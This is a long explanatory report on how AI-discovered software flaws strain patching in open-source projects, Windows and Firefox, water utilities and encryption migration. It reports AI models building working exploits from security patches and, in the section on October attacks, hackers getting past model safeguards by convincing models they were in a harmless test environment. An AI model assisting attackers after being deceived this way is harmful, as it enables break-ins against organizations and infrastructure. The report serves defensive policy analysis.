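A high- or critical-severity flaw found by Mythos Preview takes only two weeks to patch on average, but the same few people may have dozens of reports waiting, and several maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to trying to agree with a project on a pace its maintainer can sustain. The company also attaches a draft patch when it has one, but someone still has to turn the draft into a fix that is safe to ship.

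In October Anthropic tried to relieve its own bottleneck by releasing a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and do the triage themselves. By November Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers, without review by an outside firm. Garrity objects that this shifts the burden onto the people Glasswing was meant to help. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* argues that finding and disclosing flaws will not secure open-source software unless projects also have the capacity to respond.

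Companies patch their own code much faster than open-source maintainers do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched through Glasswing by November. Anthropic says this is because businesses were fixing their own software, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Mozilla also controls the code it repaired. The main constraint therefore seems to be the supply of people who can check a change and take responsibility for it. More money could increase that supply, though experienced maintainers are hard to hire quickly.

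One way around the shortage is to release patches before they are fully checked. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers finish reviewing and testing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Those customers get protection sooner but risk installing a patch that breaks something.

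The next delay comes from release schedules. Microsoft ships most security fixes once a month and makes exceptions for the most urgent ones. Mozilla recently moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, also plan more frequent releases. They had seen several cases in which another researcher independently found a flaw that AI tools had already identified. Keeping a flaw secret until the next scheduled release is riskier when many people can run similar searches.

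Installation time varies the most. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating company computers, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices, and it forces a restart on day 11. Many organizations are slower. In October, Infosecurity Magazine reported a Moody's finding that flaws already under attack typically take three months to patch.

Browser makers can act within hours because they control the updates. In October, after a researcher showed that an Indian company had issued security certificates with easily guessed keys, Google blocked them in Chrome within two hours and Mozilla blocked them in Firefox in under three, Hackaday reports. Software outside browsers had no comparable way to block them. The Java programming language is even harder to fix, because applications often include their own copy of it. After a serious flaw was discovered in November,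 administrators had to replace Java everywhere it was installed, including inside packaged applications, according to Hackaday. Equipment in hospitals and utilities can take even longer to fix.

For a well-supported product, these times fit within even the short two-month window. The total is about six weeks: two weeks to write a fix, 19 days to release it (the median for a set of recent Firefox patches) and 11 days to install it. This is only a rough guide because the figures come from different products. It also assumes that someone starts work on the flaw at once, which nobody does for thousands of open-source flaws.

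### Attacks built from patches

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to outsiders and its being installed on users' machines. During the gap, an attacker can use the fix to find the flaw in the old version, then attack people who still run it. This used to require scarce experts and a lot of time. The WannaCry ransomware spread in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 patched flaws.

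In a study for Anthropic, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI shortens this work. They gave several models 18 recent security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of them, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The version of Firefox containing the first of those fixes would not have reached users for another 18 days. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sold publicly, built two exploits with its safeguards switched off.

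The researchers then used 21 patches for the core of Windows. Microsoft keeps that source code private, which made the task considerably harder. Mythos Preview could crash the unpatched system using 18 of the flaws. For eight, it built a complete attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model completed one. On Autopatch's usual schedule, the model would have finished all eight before any device received the update. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview crashed the system using 13 of those. Ratings based on human attackers may therefore no longer be a safe guide to which patches can wait.

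These tests covered only part of a real attack. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's other protections, and the Windows exploits help only someone who can already run programs on the machine. An attacker would also have to choose targets, reach them and avoid detection. Anthropic was also testing its own restricted model, so the results did not show what the public could do.

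Epoch AI gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 the public code changes made after each of six Firefox releases between September 17 and October 26, 2026. For every release, the model produced a complete attack that let an attacker steal files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing to produce, according to Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* (2026).

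Each attack in Epoch AI's test relied on an unpublished flaw as well as the patch gap, and GLM-5.3 rediscovered that flaw every time, as *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) explains. Mozilla closed the flaw on October 27, after Epoch AI reported it. The model failed against Chrome even after Epoch AI spent about $100,000. A well-defended program can evidently still resist an open model of this strength, though a better model might succeed.

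Criminals have begun to do the same. In November, Google and Mandiant reported at least one operation that no longer needs a human to turn a newly released patch into a working attack.

This makes speed more important at every step after a fix becomes visible. If AI doubles the number of fixes but users install them no faster, attackers get twice as many clues. Xiao and colleagues also recommend reducing the number of flaws by rewriting critical components in programming languages that rule out common memory errors, or adding protections that block a whole class of attack. Those measures would last longer, but rewriting old software is a much bigger job than patching it.

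### Black October

Less than two months after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, so many serious flaws and attacks came to light within a few days of each other that security workers began calling the month "Black October".

The most serious case was in PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites whose language outsiders can identify. Two flaws allowed an attacker to take control of a web server. Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that researchers had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible but could not produce a working one. In 2026 two groups found one with AI; the security company Calif used OpenAI's models, and Wiz, which Google owns, used in-house models. The head of a third company recounts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Hackening* (2026) that his company had heard only that something was coming in PHP, and found the same problem in one night by giving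 a frontier model a very simple instruction.

PHP's maintainers announced on October 20 that they would release fixes the next day, giving administrators 18 hours to prepare. But details leaked more than 12 hours before the fixes were due, and one company published its own version of the fix six hours early, according to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*. Governments advised site owners to go offline until they could patch, and several government websites in Europe did. The official patch did not cover older versions of PHP, so volunteers had to supply updates for those.

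Attackers may not have needed the leak, since Amazon reported attacks using the flaws as early as October 17, three days before the announcement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of "Hackpocalypse"* reports that Cloudflare detected millions of attempts after the announcement. Not every attempt succeeds, so the count is better evidence of how quickly attackers moved than of how much harm they did.

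Reports of actual attacks on organizations also piled up that month, but the evidence for AI's role differs from case to case.

| Incident | Reported extent | Evidence that attackers used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins by one cybercriminal (Center for AI Safety, citing Reuters) | More than 100 companies | AI agents did the hacking on their own |
| Campaign using a tool called ARTEX (Center for AI Safety, citing Microsoft) | Hundreds of organizations targeted | The hacker automated attacks with an AI tool |
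| Attacks on Latin American financial institutions (Mother Jones, citing The Information) | 400 institutions | Hackers used models from Anthropic, Moonshot and SpaceXSI |
| Attack on French supermarkets' refrigerators (Center for AI Safety) | Not stated | Speculation only |

The Latin American campaign is the only one of the four for which reports name the models' makers. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) says that the hackers got past some safeguards by convincing the models that they were working in a harmless test environment. In the French refrigerator case, researchers at the security company Claroty used AI to develop working exploits against the same equipment in 28 minutes for about $6. This shows that AI could have helped the attackers, but does not establish that they used it this way.

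AI clearly contributed to October's trouble, but the link to open weights is weak. Researchers found the PHP flaws with closed models, and at least one large campaign relied partly on closed models whose safeguards had failed. The restriction on Mythos Preview could not have prevented the discoveries or the campaign, because the public could buy access to comparable or weaker closed models.

The documented harm is also small compared with the number of flaws. Of about 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 by mid-November, only around 200 were on the US government's list of known exploited flaws. Microsoft's October update had more than 1,400 fixes, including one for a flaw already under attack, and its November update also included one such fix. The list leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed, and some of the newer flaws may still be added. Even so, attackers seem to be using only a tiny fraction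 of the flaws AI has uncovered.

### Turbulence or disaster

In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that fears about Mythos Preview were exaggerated. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had visibly changed. He also claimed that if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought hacking would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends.

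After the PHP announcement, Lambert (2026) returned to the subject on October 30 in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He saw the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone using Epoch AI's Firefox result would still have to get victims to visit a malicious page.

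Some critics replied that nobody serious had predicted a true disaster. In response, Lambert cited the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic, which had warned that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert found Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" more reasonable, and thought the chaos so far had been confined to companies running large digital products.

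Others expect worse. Mowshowitz reports that many participants at a conference shortly before the PHP announcement predicted that the internet would become severely hostile within 6 to 12 months. He recommends making basic personal preparations without panicking. In *Black October Shows Tech Giants Racing Toward a Preventable Disaster*, Kantrowitz argues that patches cannot keep up with the flaws AI finds and that the industry will not coordinate until a catastrophe forces it to.

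Lambert is right that the two months after August brought no collapse, which is evidence against predictions of one within weeks. But two months is a short test, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool. Organizations often take three months to patch even a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, so many of October's flaws will remain usable into the new year.

His claim about April is much harder to support. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, defenders had had almost five months with Mythos Preview, and software makers had been fixing flaws at a record pace. An attacker who got the model's weights in April could have targeted Firefox when Mozilla had only just begun to fix those 271 flaws. The delay may be part of the reason the outcome in September was mild, and if so, that outcome isn't evidence that the delay was unnecessary. Glasswing's low repair rate in open-source software limits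 how much of the outcome the delay can explain, but the partners' repairs to their own products may have mattered more, and Anthropic has not published a total for those.

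## Installing fixes in water, power and hospital systems

Microsoft's update service can patch a company's laptops within about 11 days, because the maker delivers the fix and a restart takes only a few minutes. Operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and hospital devices, can rarely be patched this way. Someone has to decide when the equipment can safely stop, and often has to travel to it and change its software by hand. Many of these machines will therefore keep known flaws long after a five-month delay from AI restrictions has ended. Their owners can protect them sooner by making them harder for attackers to reach, but even that went slowly in 2026.

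### Why a fix can wait for years

Industrial equipment often outlives its maker's support for it. In April 2022, Rockwell Automation discontinued the MicroLogix 1100, a programmable logic controller (a small industrial computer that opens valves and starts pumps). The security company Forescout (2026) expects no more patches for this model, but found 349 units still reachable from the internet in August 2026. According to TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security*, the security company Securin studied 236 suppliers of water equipment and found that 42% of the flaws had no fix. Securin has a commercial interest in alarming numbers, but even a much smaller share would leave many utilities with flaws they couldn't patch.

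The FBI warned in 2022 that medical hardware often stays in use for 10 to 30 years, while support for its software can end much sooner. The US Food and Drug Administration generally doesn't need to review a change made only to improve security. But the maker still has to check that the patch leaves the device safe, and the hospital has to manage without the device during installation.

Plants that run continuously have few chances to install fixes. A US nuclear reactor typically shuts down for refueling every 18 to 24 months, so a fix that requires the reactor to be off may have to wait more than a year. Engineers also have to test changes to safety systems, for example to check that the software still shuts down a boiler when its pressure gets too high.

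Small utilities also lack people to do the work. Philip Stupak, a former US cybersecurity official, explains in MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026) that they typically have one to three technical employees, who cover several roles and rely heavily on contractors. As a result, a utility may not know what equipment it has, and it can't patch controllers or protect the modems in front of them if it doesn't know they exist. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned that contractors and suppliers install cellular modems that may not appear in any inventory.

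### From the maker's release to a running pump

A town might use a MicroLogix 1400, a controller related to the discontinued model, to run the pumps that fill its water tower. In 2017, researchers found a flaw that can let an attacker crash this controller. Newer firmware (the controller's built-in software) fixes the flaw.

The town first has to learn that new firmware exists and find out which version its controller runs. If a contractor installed it, the town may have to call them to check. Next, someone should test the update on a spare controller, because a pump that behaves unpredictably could do more harm than the flaw. Forescout recommends upgrading this model only "where testing permits", and a town without a spare or an engineer may not get past this step.

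If the test goes well, a technician saves a copy of the control program and drives to the tower while colleagues prepare to run the pumps by hand. Some controllers have a switch that blocks changes while set to "run". The technician moves the switch out of that position, loads the firmware, checks that the control program is still correct and moves the switch back. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommend this check in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) because returning the switch to "run" locks in whatever program the controller then holds.

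Each of these steps takes a day or so of work at most. Most of the delay is spent waiting for a contractor, a spare part or a quiet week, and a town with many sites has to repeat the visit at each one. Some towns evidently never finish the work. Forescout found 22 exposed controllers in cities that attackers had targeted in July 2026, and 19 of them ran firmware old enough to have the 2017 flaw. An attacker can use the flaw only if a particular communication service is switched on, and Forescout could not confirm that it was, so the finding is better evidence of how long firmware goes unchanged than of how the attackers got in.

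### Measured repair times

The telecommunications company Verizon publishes the largest regular measurement of repair times in its annual report on data breaches. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that the security company Qualys contributed more than a billion repair records. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to have used, down from 38% a year earlier.

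The median of 43 days is shorter than even the short two-month window, but it is a poor guide to how quickly plants install fixes. The records cover organizations of all kinds, and probably underrepresent utilities too small to scan their systems for flaws. The median also doesn't show how long the slowest fixes take. CISO Platform reports from the same data that even well-run programs still have 60% to 70% of the instances of known exploited flaws open after a week.

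The typical organization had 16 known exploited flaws to patch, up from 11 the year before. These data predate the recent surge in AI-discovered flaws, so AI does not explain the worsening figures. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* compares the situation to an economy with rising prices and stagnant output, because warnings are increasing but the capacity to act on them is not.

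CISA sets a deadline for fixing each flaw on its list, but only federal civilian agencies have to meet it. In April 2024, CISA gave them seven days to fix a flaw in Cisco equipment that spies were already exploiting when it became public. Tenable found that energy companies and utilities were among the slowest to fix that flaw.

The North American grid reliability standard CIP-007 requires operators of the more important facilities to evaluate new security patches at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install a patch or write a plan for limiting the risk in some other way. An operator can therefore comply for 70 days without changing any equipment, and for longer if it has a plan.

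| Repair | Time | Shortest delay window it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Median for all organizations (Verizon) | 43 days | Short (2 months) |
| Patch or written plan under the grid standard | Up to 70 days | Central (5 months) |
| Typical flaw already under attack (Moody's) | 3 months | Central (5 months) |
| Fix that must wait for a reactor's next refueling | Up to 24 months | None |
| 2017 controller flaw in the attacked cities | More than 8 years, still open | None |

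Attackers used to be slow to exploit flaws in industrial equipment too. Forescout knows of only one flaw in Rockwell's controllers that attackers have exploited. It dates from 2021, and CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws in March 2026. For years, plants may have been safer because few criminals understood their equipment. They can't rely on that for much longer if AI can build attacks on other industrial equipment as quickly and cheaply as it did in Claroty's refrigerator test.

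### The attacks on water systems in July 2026

The most serious recent attacks on US water systems apparently required no software flaw. On July 28, Minnesota reported a coordinated attack on more than 30 water systems. CISA later confirmed that attackers had targeted more than 100 systems in at least 12 states during July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026).

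The attackers locked operators out of controllers directly reachable from the internet. Some utilities had flooding, and some lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Several had to run equipment by hand or tell customers to boil their water. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in some cases the attackers also disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns. CISA said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption.

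Officials have not formally attributed the campaign to anyone, and the notices that the FBI, EPA and CISA issued on July 30 don't mention AI. Forescout points out that an attacker could have caused all the publicly described effects without exploiting a flaw, in which case even perfect patching would not have prevented them. Something similar happened between November 2023 and January 2024, when attackers took over at least 75 controllers from another maker, Unitronics, because the devices had no password or still used the default one.

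Operators also had plenty of warning. In September 2018, May 2024 and March 2026, Rockwell told customers to keep controllers off the internet. On April 7, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, the FBI, CISA and other agencies gave the same advice in an urgent alert, which the Virginia Department of Health (2026) passed on to water systems.

The coincidence shows how much an easy defense can spread during a real delay window. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 3,891 exposed Rockwell devices in the United States a day after the alert, according to VPNCentral's *Nearly 3,900 US industrial devices exposed as Iranian-linked hackers target Rockwell PLCs*. By July 30, almost four months later, the count had fallen 24% to 2,945, as Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026) reports. At that pace, owners would need nearly another year to take the rest offline, but GLM-5.3's weights became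 public four weeks after the July count.

These counts are rough and include devices outside the water industry. WaterISAC's *Why Every Published Count of Exposed Rockwell PLCs Differs* (2026) explains that scanners may count one site several times, mistake modems for controllers or include decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. One analysis from the same period found about 1,512 exposed devices in the United States, roughly half of Censys' figure. Devices also drop off the internet and come back. Comparing two counts by the same company is more informative than comparing counts by different ones, but the 24% could still be substantially wrong.

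The pace may have picked up after the attacks. Forescout found 1,706 exposed MicroLogix 1400 controllers in the United States on August 3, and Securin found 791 on November 17. The second count is less than half the first, but a difference in counting methods alone could explain the gap.

### Protections that take weeks

Taking a controller off the public internet is the most useful interim measure, because it also protects equipment that will never get a patch. The operator can keep remote access, which a small utility may need to monitor distant towers, by routing connections through a secure gateway that checks who is connecting before it passes anything on to the controller. CISA's guidance of August 21 explains how utilities can scan their own addresses to find exposed equipment. A utility that already knows what it owns can take its controllers off the public internet in days or weeks.

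Disconnection would probably have stopped most of the July attacks, since anyone could reach most of the affected controllers through a modem. It does much less against an intruder who gets in through an office computer or a contractor's account. Segmentation, or separating the office, contractor and control networks, limits how far such an intruder can go. It takes longer to set up because someone first has to map which machines need to communicate. Its adoption is also hard to measure, since a scan from outside can't show how a plant has divided its internal networks.

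Contractors can speed up these measures or make them less effective. The FBI and EPA found that several victims had similar network setups from outside suppliers, so an attack that worked on one customer could work on others. For the same reason, a contractor that corrects its standard setup could protect many utilities at once.

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. Many controllers have weak login checks or none, so utilities need to add multi-factor login at the gateway. Verizon's data suggest that organizations start this work quickly but often don't finish. SecurityWeek reports that among outside suppliers with missing or weak multi-factor login on their cloud accounts, half of the problems were gone within a month, but only 23% of the suppliers had fixed all of theirs. Utilities may well do worse, because a gateway at a pumping station is harder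 to change than a cloud account.

Practicing manual operation helps even when everything else has failed. According to the FBI and EPA, the damage in July depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation. Rehearsals mostly take staff time, but a utility can only run as many sites by hand as it has staff for. In Plymouth, Minnesota, the attack affected two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, far more sites than a utility with three technicians could run by hand for long.

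### Help for small operators

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI announced the year's largest offer of help: $1 billion in subsidized access to Daybreak, its program of AI models for vetted defenders. Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3 six days earlier, so this support came too late for the delay window that began with Mythos Preview, though it could still help in the next one.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and electricity operators, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and volunteers who maintain open-source software. It doesn't list hospitals separately, though nonprofit ones should qualify. The program's $1 billion is mostly credit for OpenAI's own products, and the company aims for customers to use it within six months. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that applying doesn't guarantee eligibility or a particular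 timeline.

A model can help a utility review its network settings, rank its flaws by urgency and test fixes for software that it controls. OpenAI says that states and utilities used an earlier offer of up to $1 million for such work after the July attacks, while their water systems kept running. It gives no figures on how many took part or how much safer they became. But a model can't do work that requires a visit to a water tower, and a utility generally can't write new firmware for a Rockwell controller. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that such operators have long lacked money, staff and time. Credits don't provide the staff or the time.

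OpenAI acknowledges that access is useful only with training and support, so it is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which serves thousands of public bodies, including utilities and public hospitals. Selected water and public-sector staff get guided training and hands-on help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) points out that the company has not said how many. Without this kind of help, a small utility that accepts the credits may find more flaws but have nobody to fix them.

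Public money is better suited to the physical work, but there is much less of it. New York announced cybersecurity standards for water systems in March 2026 and awarded more than $9 million to 153 local projects in August (Heyward, 2026, *New York awards $9M to protect water systems after cyberattacks*). That is about $60,000 per project, which might pay for gateways and a contractor's time but not for replacing a plant's controllers. The EPA offered $11.75 million for ten projects that also cover extreme weather, and restricted the grants to midsize and large water systems.

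Texas and the White House started a program on August 31 that comes closer to what small operators need. Project Watershed 250, which is still a test in one state, gives participating water utilities free assessments, defensive tools and help with repairs.

In October, Accenture, Dragos and SANS Institute (2026) committed about $10 million to a charitable scheme that would provide equipment, installation and training to up to 500 small utilities, or roughly $20,000 each. They estimate that more than 50,000 US utilities may need support, so the first phase would reach at most 1% of them. Covering 50,000 at the same cost per utility would take about $1 billion, as much as OpenAI has promised in credits, and far more installers than the scheme now has.

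## Replacing encryption before it can be broken

Cryptographers began replacing the internet's encryption in 2016 to protect it from quantum computers that still don't exist, whereas small water utilities got most of their outside help only after the attacks of July 2026. The new encryption may matter sooner than its designers expected, because US agencies warned in December 2026 that AI companies had discovered weaknesses in encryption already in use. Most connections between browsers and large websites already use the new encryption. But work has barely begun on replacing the digital signatures that prove who is at the other end, and even a ten-month delay window would be too short to replace them everywhere.

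### What a quantum computer would break

When someone opens a bank's website, public-key cryptography lets the browser and the bank's server agree on a secret key even if someone is listening. They use that key to encrypt everything that follows. Public-key cryptography also lets the server sign its messages, which proves that the customer has reached the bank and not an impostor. Phones and computers also check signatures before they install an update.

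RSA, one of the two main systems, works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. Anyone can encrypt a message with the product, but only someone who knows the two primes can decrypt it. Breaking the common 2,048-bit version would take an ordinary computer many trillions of years, according to Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*. The other main system uses a hard problem about elliptic curves and has much shorter keys.

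In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. For RSA, his method turns the search for the primes into a search for a repeating pattern. Take 15 as the product. Multiply 7 by itself repeatedly and keep only the remainder after dividing by 15:

7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1, …

The pattern repeats every four steps, so 15 divides 7⁴ − 1, which equals (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50. The number 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50 shares the factor 5, which gives the two primes. With a real key, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find where it repeats. A quantum computer could work on a combination of many powers at once, arranged so that the wrong lengths mostly cancel out. Some scientists expect a large enough machine by about the end of the decade, while others think nobody will ever build one.

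An eavesdropper doesn't have to wait for the machine to start collecting. The NSA, the US intelligence agency that both breaks codes and sets security rules for classified systems, says adversaries already store encrypted data in order to decrypt it later. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains this strategy, known as "harvest now, decrypt later". It makes the condition for being ready in time stricter:

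remaining deployment time + time the data must stay secret ≤ time until an attacker can decrypt it

If a hospital needs five years to switch and its records must stay private for 20, those records are safe only if the attack is at least 25 years away. No later upgrade can protect the copies an eavesdropper already has. A forger, by contrast, needs a working attack while someone still trusts the old signature method, so governments gave signatures a later deadline.

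### Ten years of preparation

The US standards agency NIST asked cryptographers for replacements in 2016 and published the first finished standards in August 2024, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both run on ordinary computers. Their security relies on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions) that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, even with a quantum computer. Choosing and standardizing the algorithms took about eight years, and most organizations had not started installing them by then.

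An executive order of June 2026 requires US agencies to use post-quantum key agreement on their most important systems by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031 (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies have until 2035 to finish everything else. Britain wants the most important work done by January 1, 2031, and Australia asks organizations to stop using the old public-key methods by the end of 2030. These dates may soon move, since NIST said on December 3 that it would publish a faster timetable for retiring the old methods (Soghoian 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*).

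Even the existing deadlines look optimistic given how long earlier changes took. According to a NIST paper cited by the security vendor Qryptonic (2025), the complete move from the Triple DES cipher to its successor, AES, took 23 years. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) gives the example of DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's address records. Federal agencies were supposed to adopt it by December 2009, but NIST can still find federal domains without it.

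### Fast encryption, slow signatures

Cloudflare started its post-quantum work in 2016 and turned on the new key agreement by default in 2022, two years before the standard was final, according to Head Topics' *Cloudflare、耐量子暗号への完全移行を2027年に前倒し*. Firefox followed in October 2024. Automatic browser updates then brought it to most users.

| What someone measured | Post-quantum key agreement | Post-quantum signatures |
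|---|---|---|
| People's browser connections to Cloudflare | 73% | Not yet |
| Firefox connections to all websites (Mozilla) | 52% | Almost none |
| Origin servers (Tom's Hardware) | 18% | No figure |
| 40 well-known websites (Xataka) | 37 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

Firefox's share is lower than Cloudflare's because Firefox also connects to servers whose owners haven't turned on the new method. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* names this as the main obstacle. The 18% figure, from Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*, covers the servers that hold a site's content, which often sit behind a company like Cloudflare. A visitor's connection may therefore use the new method only as far as Cloudflare and the old one from there to the site's server.

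The test of 40 sites in Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica* shows that signatures are further behind. A website proves its identity with a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the site's key by signing it. That authority's key is usually signed in another certificate, and the chain ends in a root certificate that the browser already trusts. No publicly trusted authority issues post-quantum certificates yet. Tom's Hardware reports that a connection using existing post-quantum methods exchanges about 15 kilobytes, enough to slow it noticeably. Cloudflare and Mozilla favor a more compact design, Merkle Tree Certificates, which Cloudflare plans to issue for free from early 2027.

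Hurst points out that if an attacker can forge certificates under an old root, every device that still trusts that root remains exposed, even if it also trusts the new one. Besides issuing new certificates, someone therefore has to remove the old root from routers, payment terminals and cars as well as browsers. Some cash machines and industrial controllers are decades old and will need new hardware, according to Head Topics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography*.

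### The lattice papers of November 30

In the second half of November, rumors spread that AI had broken RSA. Elon Musk wrote that he had heard so "from a few people". *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes how nearly two dozen cryptographers had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess such discoveries, and how their promise of a statement made the speculation worse.

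An unreleased Claude model found a new way for a quantum computer to attack some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to one of four papers that Anthropic published on November 30. The method beats earlier ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses. For real keys it is dramatically slower, as Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). None of the four papers concerned RSA.

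The review group had seen the results before publication. In an initial assessment, it estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the weakest version of the standards, and it found no new attack for ordinary computers (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). A proof-checking program had confirmed that the proofs follow from formal versions of the claims, but only AI models had compared those versions with the papers.

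The result still matters for the migration because organizations are moving to algorithms that may have flaws of their own. Anthropic said it had less long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use, although the other three papers increased its confidence in unstructured ones. Anthropic and the review group recommend combining different methods, as most browsers already do for key agreement. In such a hybrid, an attacker has to break both ML-KEM and an older elliptic-curve method to read the traffic.

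### What the NSA was referring to

On December 2, the NSA told the owners of classified and military systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use today. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle then endorsed the government's guidance.

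The discoveries were almost certainly not the lattice papers. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different finding, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also said the warning related to other algorithms. The NSA would hardly have urged everyone to adopt lattice methods immediately if it had just learned that they were weak.

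It is less certain what the finding does concern. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains widely used encryption software, argues that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He bases this on the algorithms that the NSA told operators to look for. They include P-256 and, by implication, Curve25519, the two curves that protect most web connections, but not RSA or the larger curve P-384. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA mentioned no progress in building quantum ones.

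Hurst, who has worked on such migrations, is not convinced. Earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and large RSA keys, so he would expect the new advice to include them with or without an attack. Xataka adds that the NSA dropped P-256 in 2015 and that nobody ever confirmed an attack on it.

Two anonymous sources support Valsorda. One told NBC News that unreleased research by OpenAI and Anthropic had sharply shortened the time until attackers could break P-256 and Curve25519, and that RSA was unaffected. The other told Bruce Schneier that P-256 was "broken", though cryptographers use this word even for impractical attacks. The two reports may not be independent, and both appeared after Valsorda's widely discussed post. Cloudflare's chief executive, who says he was briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected, but this may simply be caution.

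The best explanation is that AI found a faster way for ordinary computers to attack 256-bit curves. As of December 4, no agency or company had confirmed this or said what an attack would cost. Mozilla's engineers, who hadn't been told the details either, assume well-funded states may now be able to break at least one common system, which they call an "immediate but narrow threat" to high-value targets.

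### What could change within the delay window

Before anyone replaces an algorithm, someone has to check that the attack on it works. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that a complete attack is easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. Checking a partial speedup is much harder, since AI models also produce many convincing but wrong results.

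Designers can drop an algorithm very quickly if nobody has deployed it. Earlier in 2026, one of Anthropic's restricted Mythos models took 60 hours to halve the effective key strength of HAWK, a candidate signature method that had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack in July. The designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours later, according to Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*.

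The time needed to replace algorithms already in use depends on which ones fail. The estimates below assume that defenders know which algorithms to replace and that each algorithm's share of use starts at its late 2026 level.

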